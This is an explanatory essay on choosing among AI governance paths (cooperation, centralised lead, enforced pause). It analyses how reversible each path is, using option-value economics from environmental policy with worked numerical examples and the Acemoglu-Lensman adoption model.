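# Irreversibility, lock-in and option value in choosing how to govern AI

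## What are the choices, and what makes one of them irreversible?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about how governments and developers should steer its arrival, largely because they disagree about how hard it is to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend (alignment) and how much time remains to work on it. Most proposals follow one of three paths. Several actors can keep developing AI under shared rules, one state or close alliance can concentrate the work and try to stay decisively ahead, or states can agree to stop development above some level and check that everyone has stopped.

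A common argument holds that anyone who does not yet know how dangerous AI will be should start with cooperation, because it leaves a pause and a centralised lead available for later, while either of those would be hard to undo. The reasoning borrows from the theory of option value, which has a long history in economics and environmental law.

### The three paths

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, December 2024) sets out this argument and compares the paths in detail. Its intended readers are people who try to influence Western governments, international summits and the leading AI companies.

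Cooperative development, in their account, means that several actors keep building AI, defensive and safety technology gets priority, and nobody seeks sole control. Regulation gives trustworthy developers a lead over careless ones. They use it to work on biodefence, cyberdefence, tools that check whether a model is aligned, and AI forecasting that helps officials defuse conflicts, and society then adopts these tools widely. The authors expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, and the plan is meant only to widen the gap between responsible and irresponsible developers. The state's role ranges from light incentives to "soft nationalisation", in which a few favoured companies work closely with a government.

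Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a prominent advocate of cooperation, favours one of the lighter options. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* for technology that makes defence easier than attack without handing more power to a central authority. His first choice of regulation is legal liability for users of AI and for the companies that build and offer it. As a fallback if liability proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to impose a pause by cutting its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

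A centralised lead, which Martin and colleagues call Strategic Advantage, concentrates development in one state or alliance, usually the United States and its allies. The government nationalises its AI companies, or ties them to itself so closely that they are effectively nationalised. It builds very large computing infrastructure, attracts the best researchers, and may hold rivals back with export controls or cyber operations. Proponents hope this will produce an aligned AI project, answerable to an elected government, that is too far ahead for any rival to threaten. Martin and colleagues name Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as one proponent. He expects transformative AI soon and thinks the pressure to race is too strong to avoid, so he sees winning the race as the only workable plan.

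An enforced pause, or Global Moratorium, is a binding, verified international halt to AI development above a set capability or computing level. States cap the computing power used in training, control the sale of advanced chips, and give international institutions enough access to check compliance. The halt can begin at once or wait for a trigger, such as an AI system that automates AI research. Its supporters, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, generally intend it to be temporary. *A Narrow Path*, a report that Martin and colleagues cite, proposes a twenty-year halt, after which development would resume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that would prohibit building AI far beyond human ability until developers can do so safely. The paper acknowledges that the United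 States would give up its technological lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs, but it argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race would be worse.

Actual proposals do not fit neatly into these categories. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the AI Futures Project as wanting "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly", which sounds much more like cooperative development. A pause can also end in centralisation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global development project as one way to end a halt, and warns that such a project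 could become powerful compared with any one signatory state. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) divide the options differently, into non-proliferation, a regime built on verification, and an international monopoly. They think it is too soon to tell which is most feasible, though they find policies that would be useful under all three. Plans that combine two paths are hard to place in an argument that ranks whole paths by reversibility.

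### How the paths compare

Martin and colleagues rank the paths on a grid with two variables. The first is time, counted in years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The second is alignment difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10 that comes from Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. At levels 1 to 3 current methods suffice, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers. Levels 4 to 7 call for methods that are still experimental, such as tools for reading a model's internal states. Levels 8 to 10 demand fundamentally new approaches, or no approach works at all. Condensed to nine cells, their preferences look like this:

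| Time left | Easy alignment (1–3) | Moderate (4–7) | Very hard (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Centralised lead; a pause if time is extremely short | Centralised lead or pause | Pause |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation with stronger institutions; a centralised lead remains attractive at levels 5–6 | Pause, above all under ten years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

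Cooperation is the choice throughout the bottom row because twenty years give research and institutions time to catch up, even if alignment is very hard. In the top row, the incentives to race or defect are too strong for shared rules to hold. Where alignment is very hard, racing is pointless for everyone, since the winner builds a system it cannot control.

Each cell in the grid gives the better path for someone who already knows the time left and the difficulty, but nobody knows either. The authors conceded to critics that a ranking across all the possibilities would probably place the pause higher than the separate cells do. The grid also assumes rough indifference among the three paths at the start, which the authors call unrealistic.

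It also assumes that all three are feasible in principle, which requires that China be open to good-faith engagement, that strong evidence of danger be able to slow development, and that regulators be able to write safety tests that work. The authors think the paths differ in how easily advocates could get governments to adopt them, with cooperation easiest and the pause hardest. Later work gives the pause somewhat better odds in theory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study, finds that a halt on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest once the state puts the expected harm from losing control above the gains from winning, but it concedes that competition still dominates actual geopolitics. Cooperation between the largest rivals is also limited so far. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security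 Policy (GCSP), describes a planned American–Chinese protocol for keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists, which is much narrower than joint rules for development.

The paper discusses reversibility when it turns from known conditions to unknown ones. It concludes that under uncertainty, defaulting to flexible approaches like cooperation "may be prudent, provided the circumstances allow for it", because a centralised lead and a pause "potentially lock in certain trajectories", while cooperation gives the most room to change course. This conclusion is more careful than the version in circulation.

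That last condition matters because the grid itself rules out cooperation on very short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His forecast falls in or near the grid's top row, where the default may not be available.

The claim also groups the lead with the pause, which the body of the paper does not quite support. Martin and colleagues say that cooperation can turn into a centralised lead, and that it can turn into a pause fairly directly, through increasingly strict controls on the most advanced models. Leaving a centralised lead is far harder, they say, because racing destroys the trust that cooperation and a pause both rely on. A move from a pause to a centralised lead also looks infeasible to them, but they think a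 move from a pause to cooperation may be feasible, and some pause plans intend it. By their account, a pause is therefore much easier to reverse than a lead. They base these judgements on reasoning, and neither measure how often such moves succeed nor give numerical estimates.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, complains that the word is poorly defined. Time runs in one direction, so any loss is irreversible in a sense, and a word that covers every loss cannot help anyone choose. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. An action's position on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether something else can replace what was lost.

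A path for governing AI can reasonably be called irreversible if it is impossible to undo, or so costly or slow to undo that nobody will do it in time. How reversible a path is depends on four things.

Cost is the most obvious barrier to reversing a choice. It includes money and whatever else a state gives up by turning back, such as a lead over a rival. Verbruggen lets the cost of revoking an action change over time, which suits AI well because a step that costs little to reverse this year may cost a great deal to reverse once companies, armies and other governments have adjusted to it.

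The time needed to reverse a choice matters separately, because the reversal has to be finished before a deadline. Suppose a treaty takes three years to renegotiate. A government that expects transformative AI in twenty years can treat the treaty as reversible, but one that expects it in two years might as well treat the treaty as permanent.

The switching probability is the chance that a move from one path to another succeeds when it is needed. A government may have enough money and time to switch and still fail, because a move to cooperation or to a pause needs other governments to agree. Phrases such as "far more challenging" are rough verbal estimates of this probability.

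Whether a choice can be reversed also depends on who has the power to reverse it. In the more advanced version of Buterin's reserve pause, industrial AI chips run only if they receive signatures from three international bodies every week, and the signatures cover all chips or none. Any one body could therefore stop the world's large AI computers by refusing to sign, but restarting them would take all three. This makes the halt easy to begin and hard to end, although the technical step is equally small in both directions. A company, a voter or a small state outside the three bodies could not reverse either decision.

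These measures can give different results, and the word "irreversible" alone doesn't make clear which one the speaker means. It may also express a preference. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the environmental literature, found that researchers use the terms normatively as well as descriptively. AI policy is at least as prone to this. People who call a pause or a centralised lead irreversible have often already decided against it.

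### Undoing a policy and undoing its consequences

A government can repeal a law or leave a treaty, but it may not be able to restore the conditions that existed before. People who argue about lock-in often confuse reversing a decision with reversing its effects.

A change of administration can be enough to undo AI safety rules. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rolled back most of the Biden-era AI safety rules in the United States during 2025. This is some evidence against the worry that AI safety rules will last forever, although a national rule is easier to drop than a treaty with inspectors and foreign signatories.

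Open weights show how hard it can be to undo a policy's effects, even when the policy itself is easy to reverse. They are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can copy and run them. A developer that regrets publishing them can delete the files from its site the next day, but that doesn't remove the copies other people have already made.

Some policies cause harm only when they end. Martin and colleagues worry about a pause that stops frontier research but lets chip makers keep improving their hardware. When the pause ends, developers can run new algorithms on much faster chips, and AI may advance more abruptly than it would have without the pause (a hardware overhang). *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, raises a similar worry that if a slowdown deal collapses, the race afterwards would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried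 the deal. This argument is based on a scenario, with no historical case behind it. If it is right, signatories could leave such a deal but could not return to the situation they were in before it.

A policy can be easy to change even when its effects are lasting. A centralised lead is considered hard to reverse because of its consequences, chiefly an arms race and lost trust, which would persist even if the leading state dismantled its project. Cooperation consists largely of rules that governments can tighten or drop, but its advocates expect dangerous capabilities to spread while those rules are in force, and capabilities are hard to contain once they have spread.

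### What flexibility is worth

Earlier choices make some later ones harder, which social scientists call path dependence. It affects all three paths. For example, a government that has spent five years training chip inspectors can join a pause more easily than one that has just closed its export-control office. Lock-in is the extreme case, a state of affairs so hard to change that it persists even if most people come to want something else. One of Martin and colleagues' criteria for a successful strategy is that it should not permanently lock in any set of values, even attractive ones, because that would rule out further moral progress.

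Option value is the extra value a choice has because it leaves a later decision open. A traveller who pays more for a refundable ticket is buying option value. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should likewise buy an "option" to prevent it later. His *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in.

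That description complicates the case for cooperation. In environmental policy, freezing the status quo usually means not acting, such as not building a dam or not felling a forest. Applied unchanged to AI, the principle seems to recommend a pause, since continued development might do irreversible harm. Martin and colleagues favor cooperation because they think a pause would also be hard to undo. Both sides can appeal to option value, but the concept does not settle which of them is right about the facts.

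The factual dispute is about three questions. How reversible is each path, in its consequences as well as its rules? Will useful information about timelines and alignment arrive while a change of course is still possible? If it does, will anyone be able to act on it? If the information doesn't arrive in time, a government that kept its options open will have made sacrifices to stay flexible and have no better idea how to use that flexibility. If it arrives but can't be acted on, the government may know exactly what it ought to do but no longer be able to do it because of its rivals, its own companies or the speed of events.

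## What is it worth to keep an option open?

Economists began to quantify the value of flexibility in 1974, in work on whether governments should develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) opened *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* with Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain events as certain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and called its main result the irreversibility effect. If development is permanent and the planner will know more about its consequences later, a planner who ignores the prospect of learning will develop too readily.

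That much is close to common sense. The formula behind it is more useful, because it also shows when waiting is a mistake.

### Quasi-option value

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a simple form of the model. A planner can develop a tract of land in either of two periods, and development is permanent. The planner knows what each choice would bring in the first period but not in the second, because that depends on an uncertain fact, θ, such as whether a plant growing there has a medical use. The planner learns θ before the second period begins.

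Write B₁(0) for the first period's benefit from leaving the land alone, and B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) for the second period's benefit from undeveloped and developed land. If the planner leaves the land alone at first and expects to learn θ, that choice is worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. A planner who expects to learn nothing has to make the second choice on averages alone, so leaving the land alone is worth only

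V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V*(0). It is never negative, because an informed planner can pick the better use of the land for each value of θ, while an uninformed one has to pick a single use for all of them. The informed planner could still pick that same use every time, so information cannot lower the average payoff.

Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) connects quasi-option value to the value of information in general. Quasi-option value is what the information is worth to someone who has kept the choice open, because a planner who has already developed the land can no longer use it to make a better decision.

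None of this depends on risk aversion, so a planner who cares only about averages would still give something up to keep the option. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that economists had earlier used the term "option value" for a different quantity, which does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of corn from the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant is perennial, and breeders might have been able to pass that trait on to commercial corn. They assumed that preserving the land had a 25 per cent chance of bringing any later benefit, up to a maximum of $6.82 billion, and that developing it had a 90 per cent chance. The average later benefit was $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development, so a planner who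 looked only at those averages would develop at once for any immediate gain. But the option value was $0.33 billion, so even a 25 per cent chance of benefit was enough to justify delay unless the immediate gain was larger than that. The probabilities were assumed, so the result only illustrates the method.

### A project that can start now or later

A hypothetical project, such as building a dam or publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed once it has started. It gains 100 in a good state of the world, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 80 in a bad one. Starting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it.

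Suppose the decision maker can also wait for one period, which shrinks every payoff to 90 per cent of its original size. If they learn the true state in the meantime, they start the project only in the good state, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. If they learn nothing, they start it anyway, one period late, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 28 = 25.2. The quasi-option value is 54 − 25.2 = 28.8, which equals the average loss that the information prevents (0.4 × 72).

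Waiting has an expected payoff of 54, compared with 28 for acting now, even though delay reduces the payoff by a tenth. Waiting would still be better if delay halved every payoff, since its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 50 = 30.

The net benefit of waiting can be negative even when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this distinction in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value need not be positive. They said he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting. Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversible actions were wrong, only that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and that a decision-maker must then weigh those benefits "against costs in the usual way".

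If the project's chance of the good state rises to 0.9, starting now is worth 82 and waiting for full information is worth 81. The quasi-option value is still positive, at 7.2, but the decision maker should start immediately.

Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to a list of benefits. It comes out of a properly structured decision analysis. They describe it as a correction, a kind of notional tax on development, for analysts who have left future learning out of their calculations. An analyst who has already allowed for learning has no correction to make. Similarly, someone who prefers cooperation on AI because governments can adjust it as they learn, and then adds "option value" as a further benefit, has counted the same advantage twice.

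*Investment Under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, examines the problem as businesses face it. A firm that can build a factory now, or wait until next year to see which way prices move, holds something like a call option on a share, which is the right but not the obligation to buy the share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, and the firm should count the option's lost value as part of the cost.

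Fisher thought that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was formally the same as the environmental economists'. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005), Mensink and Requate showed that the two differ. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan for someone who can wait minus the value of the best plan for someone who must choose now or never, which in the example is 54 − 28 = 26. Mensink and Requate split this option value into the value of the information, here 28.8, and the value of delay by itself, here 25.2 − 28 = −2.8.

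*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a decision rule for each version. Waiting is better whenever the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive, but a positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. It has to be added to the "simple option value", which is the value of being able to start late without having learned anything, and the project should start now only if its present value exceeds the sum. In the example, the present value is 28 and the sum is 54 (28.8 plus 25.2), so the project should wait. Comparing 28 with the quasi-option value of 28.8 alone would also favor waiting, but only by coincidence.

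### How good the information has to be

Full information is an optimistic assumption, so suppose instead that waiting yields a test result that is right 75 per cent of the time, whichever state is the true one. After an unfavourable result, the chance of the good state falls from 60 to 33 per cent. Going ahead would then lose 18 on average, so the decision maker holds back. Waiting for this test is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 90 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 72 = 33.3, which is still more than 28.

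A test that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the decision maker would go ahead whatever the result. An unfavourable result only lowers the chance of the good state to 50 per cent, and at those odds the project still gains 9 on average. Waiting for the result therefore incurs the loss from delay without improving the decision.

| Accuracy of the test | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Better choice (starting now is worth 28) |
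|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.2 | 0 | Start now |
| 67% | 26.7 | 1.5 | Start now |
| 75% | 33.3 | 8.1 | Wait |
| 90% | 45.7 | 20.5 | Wait |
| 100% | 54 | 28.8 | Wait |

The test can change the decision once it is about 65 per cent accurate, but its benefit doesn't outweigh the loss from delay until it is about 69 per cent accurate. Between those figures, it is better to decide without waiting for the result.

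Hanemann's condition also shows up in these numbers. For someone who has already decided to wait, the 75 per cent test is worth 8.1. For someone who could still start now, it is worth only 33.3 − 28 = 5.3, so a research programme that cost more than that would not be worthwhile. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 note points out that information usually takes money and effort to produce, and sometimes costs more than it is worth. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

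Two people can therefore agree about AI's dangers and benefits and still disagree about whether to hold back, if one expects safety evaluations over the next few years to be only slightly better than guessing and the other expects them to be right nine times in ten. The model also assumes that people will learn the same things whether or not the project goes ahead, which is doubtful for a technology that people learn about largely by using it.

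### When the restraint itself sticks

We have assumed so far that a decision maker who waits will learn the truth and can then start the project if the news is good. Real restrictions aren't always so easy to lift. A government that restricts a technology "for now" may later find that the companies with the expertise have closed, or that some people will defend the restriction whatever the evidence.

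Let k be the probability that a temporary restriction never ends, in which case the project yields nothing. Waiting for full information is then worth 54(1 − k), which falls below 28 once k exceeds about 0.48. The decision maker can therefore accept a chance of up to about 48% that the restriction becomes permanent.

With the less accurate 75 per cent test, waiting is worth 33.3(1 − k), so starting now becomes the better choice at a much lower k, about 0.16. A restriction that depends on mediocre evidence is therefore worth imposing only if it is quite easy to lift. For a pause on AI, k has to be estimated from evidence, and the record of earlier moratoriums is somewhat relevant.

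The result also depends on how bad the bad state is. If the loss were 150 instead of 80, starting now would be worth nothing on average, and no value of k could make it better than waiting. Above 150, even a permanent ban would be better than starting now. Someone who expects loss of control over AI to end in human extinction assumes a very large loss, and can reasonably accept a pause that may never end. Someone who gives the good state a 90 per cent chance and keeps the loss at 80 would not wait even if the restriction were certain to end on time. Both reason correctly about options, so an argument about options will not resolve their disagreement.

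Even when the possible loss is very large, waiting is worth 54(1 − k). This value falls as k rises, because a restriction that sticks loses the benefit of a technology that might have turned out to be safe. So even a supporter of a pause who believes the danger is extreme has a reason to want terms under which the pause can end.

### Two irreversibilities that pull against each other

Climate economists had to deal with this problem early, because delay and action can both have permanent effects. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, and the money companies spend on equipment to reduce emissions can't be recovered if the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between these two facts. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less than it otherwise would, in case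 the damage is permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted.

In the land model, waiting meant leaving nature alone, but in pollution policy it usually means letting the pollution continue, so failing to act can be the irreversible step. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a lake that receives too many nutrients, so that algae spread and the trout decline. If the authorities stop the inflow early enough, the trout may come back after some years. If they act too late, another species may have taken the trout's place, and the trout may never return even when the water is nearly clean.

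They generalise the formula to handle such cases. The analyst works out what later information would be worth if the authorities control the pollution now, then what it would be worth if they do not, and subtracts the second figure from the first. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for control if the result is positive and weakens it if the result is negative. The original land model is a special case in which information has no use after development, so its value under development is always zero and the correction always favours preservation.

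The made-up project can show both effects at once. Let r be the probability that a decision maker who starts the project and then learns that the state is bad can still stop it in time to avoid the loss. Starting now is then worth 28 + 32r, and waiting for full information is worth 54(1 − k). If r is 0.5 and k is 0.2, the two options are nearly equal, with starting now worth 44 and waiting worth 43.2. If k is zero instead, waiting is worth 54 and is clearly better.

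Roughly speaking, cooperation lets development continue and relies on changing course later if the news is bad, so its value depends on r, the probability of that change. A pause holds development back and relies on a later decision to resume, so its value depends on k. Martin and colleagues prefer cooperation under uncertainty, which amounts to believing that r is fairly high and k is not small. The real choice is more complicated, since cooperation comes in degrees and the loss may arrive gradually, but calling one path "flexible" does not establish the value of r or k.

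In 1980 Larry Epstein made the more general point that the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. It depends on how the first choice affects what a decision maker can do with later information. The same project is an example when k and r are both 0.5. If no information is coming, starting now is worth 28 and waiting is worth 12.6, a difference of 15.4. If full information is coming, starting now is worth 44 and waiting is worth 27, a difference of 17. The expected information slightly strengthens the case for starting, because a decision maker who has started can make better use of it than one who may be stuck behind a permanent restriction.

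The simple rule can also fail when there are intermediate options. Fisher and Hanemann prove their result for a choice between full development and none, and Hanemann notes that some of his paper's conclusions need changing when a planner can choose any level in between. AI policy mostly involves choosing levels, such as how much computing power a training run may use or who may have access to a model.

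Models that include both environmental and economic irreversibility don't yield a single rule. Saphores and Carr studied investment to cut a long-lived pollutant. They found no simple effect when uncertainty about the environment was small, because the two irreversibilities worked against each other. When uncertainty was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions at once. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes policy as following two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

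Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, separate random fluctuations in the cost of pollution from uncertainty about its long-run trend, which people usually lump together. In their model, a planner decides when to pay for a single, permanent cut in emissions. The planner cannot see whether the trend is rising or falling, but updates a belief about it as the figures come in. The best policy is to make the cut once confidence in a rising trend passes a threshold, which goes up over time. In their numerical results, stronger random fluctuations delay the cut on average, as the usual argument for waiting would suggest. A steeper trend in either direction brings the cut forward.

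That finding is a reason to be wary of the claim "we are too uncertain to act", whichever kind of uncertainty is meant. In this model, noise in the monthly evidence about AI systems and doubt about where the technology is heading have opposite effects on when to act. The model cannot show whether AI risk behaves anything like the cost of pollution.

### When a rival can move first

All of these models have one decision maker. Fujii and Ishikawa (2011), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, put two players into the land model and found that more information, or more freedom to delay, can leave the players worse off in total, which cannot happen to a single rational planner. In their model, this happens when the player who goes second gets the larger share of the later gains, so neither wants to go first. Together they lose early benefits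 that a single planner would have taken.

AI developers more often worry about the reverse case, in which the first mover gets the larger share. Under that assumption, both players in the model develop immediately in some situations where a single planner would wait. The information then has no value, because both have already developed by the time it arrives.

Now suppose two rivals can each start the made-up project, and whoever starts first takes all the gains and losses. If both start together, they split them. If both wait for full information, each can expect 27. If only one starts now, it gets 28 and the other gets nothing. If both start now, each gets 14. Each rival does better by starting now, whatever the other does, so both start and each gets about half of what it could have expected if both had waited. A single decision maker would have gained 26 from being able to wait, but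 neither rival gains anything from it.

The difference between 28 and 27 is small, and if going first cost slightly more, it would be stable for both sides to wait. The example shows only how easily competition can destroy an option that seems valuable. A government that wants to wait for better evidence about AI therefore has to consider whether its rivals will wait too, and most of the value of waiting may depend on an agreement with them.

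### The case against early AI laws, and its mirror image

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses this theory to argue against passing AI laws early. He disputes the common complaint that legislators must hurry to catch up with technology, and thinks a widening gap between technology and the law is often a reason to wait. Regulators hold what he calls a regulatory real option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. A new rule's total value therefore includes its effect on later flexibility as well as its immediate net benefits.

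He adds that some law still applies to AI while legislators wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. He accepts that delay leaves companies uncertain, and thinks this is why some of them ask for federal legislation. But he thinks hasty state laws could leave everyone worse off.

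Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper makes the same argument in reverse. If the authorities control pollution now, they can allow it again if they later learn that the lake was in no danger, but later controls won't help if the lake has already suffered permanent damage. Applied to AI development, this argument comes close to Sunstein's case for freezing the status quo.

The two arguments differ over what is hard to undo. Rinehart treats the law as the lasting commitment and the technology as something regulators can correct later. In the example's terms, he takes both k and r to be high, but his essay offers little evidence for either. The quick rollback of Biden-era AI safety rules counts against a high k, at least for rules that can be repealed without a vote in Congress. His point is stronger for laws that make companies spend heavily on compliance than for a duty to report incidents, which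 a legislature could repeal with few lasting effects.

Advocates of restraint must also defend their assumptions that the evidence will be accurate enough to change somebody's mind and that the restriction will end if the evidence is reassuring. In the example, if the test had been right only 60 per cent of the time, the decision maker should not have waited, however easy the restriction was to lift.

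*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of how firms adopt AI, compares full deployment and waiting with a middle course, a limited pilot. In the model, greater uncertainty about future AI systems makes waiting and the pilot more valuable but does not change the value of full deployment. The pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. A legislature could similarly start with a narrow rule, and a developer could give a small group access to an AI model before releasing it more widely. However, Tewari leaves out competition between firms and assumes that a firm that abandons a pilot loses no more than it spent, which might not hold for a trial of a dangerous AI system.

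Tewari also repeats a caution from research on corporate strategy that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision still to make. Each of these conditions is in doubt when a government puts off regulating AI. The government will probably keep its legal authority to act, but it may lose the practical ability to do so once a large part of the economy depends on AI companies.

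Rinehart's brief answer to people who worry about existential risk is that detection matters more than prevention for such risks. But detection helps only if somebody can still stop the harm after finding it. When r is zero, starting the project now is worth 28 whether or not the decision maker later learns that the state was bad.

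## Does waiting produce the information that would justify it?

Waiting has quasi-option value only if people learn something before they have to decide, so anyone arguing for delaying AI needs to explain where the new knowledge will come from. Some may come with time, as slow side effects appear and scientists continue to study existing systems (learning by waiting). Some may come only from building stronger systems or using them more widely (learning by doing). Since 2023 a few economists have modelled AI as a technology that may prove harmful and that nobody can fully withdraw. In these models, learning by waiting tends to favour going slowly, while learning by doing can be a reason to speed up, even for someone who expects the technology to do more harm than good.

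### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks, that outweigh its benefits. If this happens, which the paper terms a disaster, each sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of language models even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

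Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives at a random moment, at a constant rate of λ per year. Every quiet year is therefore mild evidence that no disaster is coming, and the planner's probability of one, μ, falls according to Bayes's rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If λ is 0.05, a disaster that is coming takes twenty years to arrive on average. A planner who starts with a 20 per cent probability that one is coming will still put it at 18.4 per cent after two years without a disaster, and at 8.4 per cent after twenty.

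Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology when

αQN − QO > μλη[QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The table explains the symbols and gives each one an invented value for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| QO, QN | Quality of the old and the new technology | 1 and 1.2 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of each | 0.01, and 0.03 or 0.04 |
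| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality | 1.5 |
| μ | Probability that the technology is the disastrous kind | 0.1 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 0.05 |
| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate | 0.05 |

The left side is the sector's gain this year from using the new technology. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, and the bracket is the loss from being stuck. Its first term is the present value of everything the sector could have produced with the old technology. The second is the present value of what it produces with the new technology, minus the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that δ is at least as large as α, so the second term is never positive, and subtracting it never reduces the loss.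 They also assume that gN is smaller than ρ, since otherwise the value of the future would be infinite. The condition is the same in the journal version, and their *Online Appendix* (2024) uses it with both sides divided by QN.

In the example, the gain from switching is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. When the new technology grows by 3 per cent a year, the expected loss is 0.0025 × (25 + 30) = 0.1375, so the sector should switch. When it grows by 4 per cent, the expected loss is 0.0025 × (25 + 60) = 0.2125, so the sector should wait.

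The sector need wait only about four months for the condition to hold, because the planner's belief keeps falling and the new technology keeps pulling ahead of the old one. If a disaster would do twice as much damage (δ = 3), the sector should wait about four and a half years at 3 per cent growth and nearly nine years at 4 per cent.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because harm is proportional to quality and so grows faster too. Raising gN from 3 to 4 per cent halves ρ − gN, which doubles the present value of the permanent harm from 30 to 60, while this year's gain stays at 0.2. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's benefits in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. As gN approaches ρ, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

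Faster growth also widens the quality gap between the two technologies, which can make faster adoption the better choice for a time. But Acemoglu and Lensman prove that after some date the effect favoring caution outweighs this one.

The result depends heavily on whether harm grows with the quality of the technology. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman work out a version in which each sector's damage is a fixed amount. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, as one would expect, and adoption is much quicker overall. The abstract of the journal version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), accordingly limits the claim to damages that are "large and proportional". Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the feared harms from AI are proportional. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since attackers can do more damage with a more capable model. It is less obvious for pupils who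 learn less because a chatbot writes their essays, since chatbots could already do that a few years ago.

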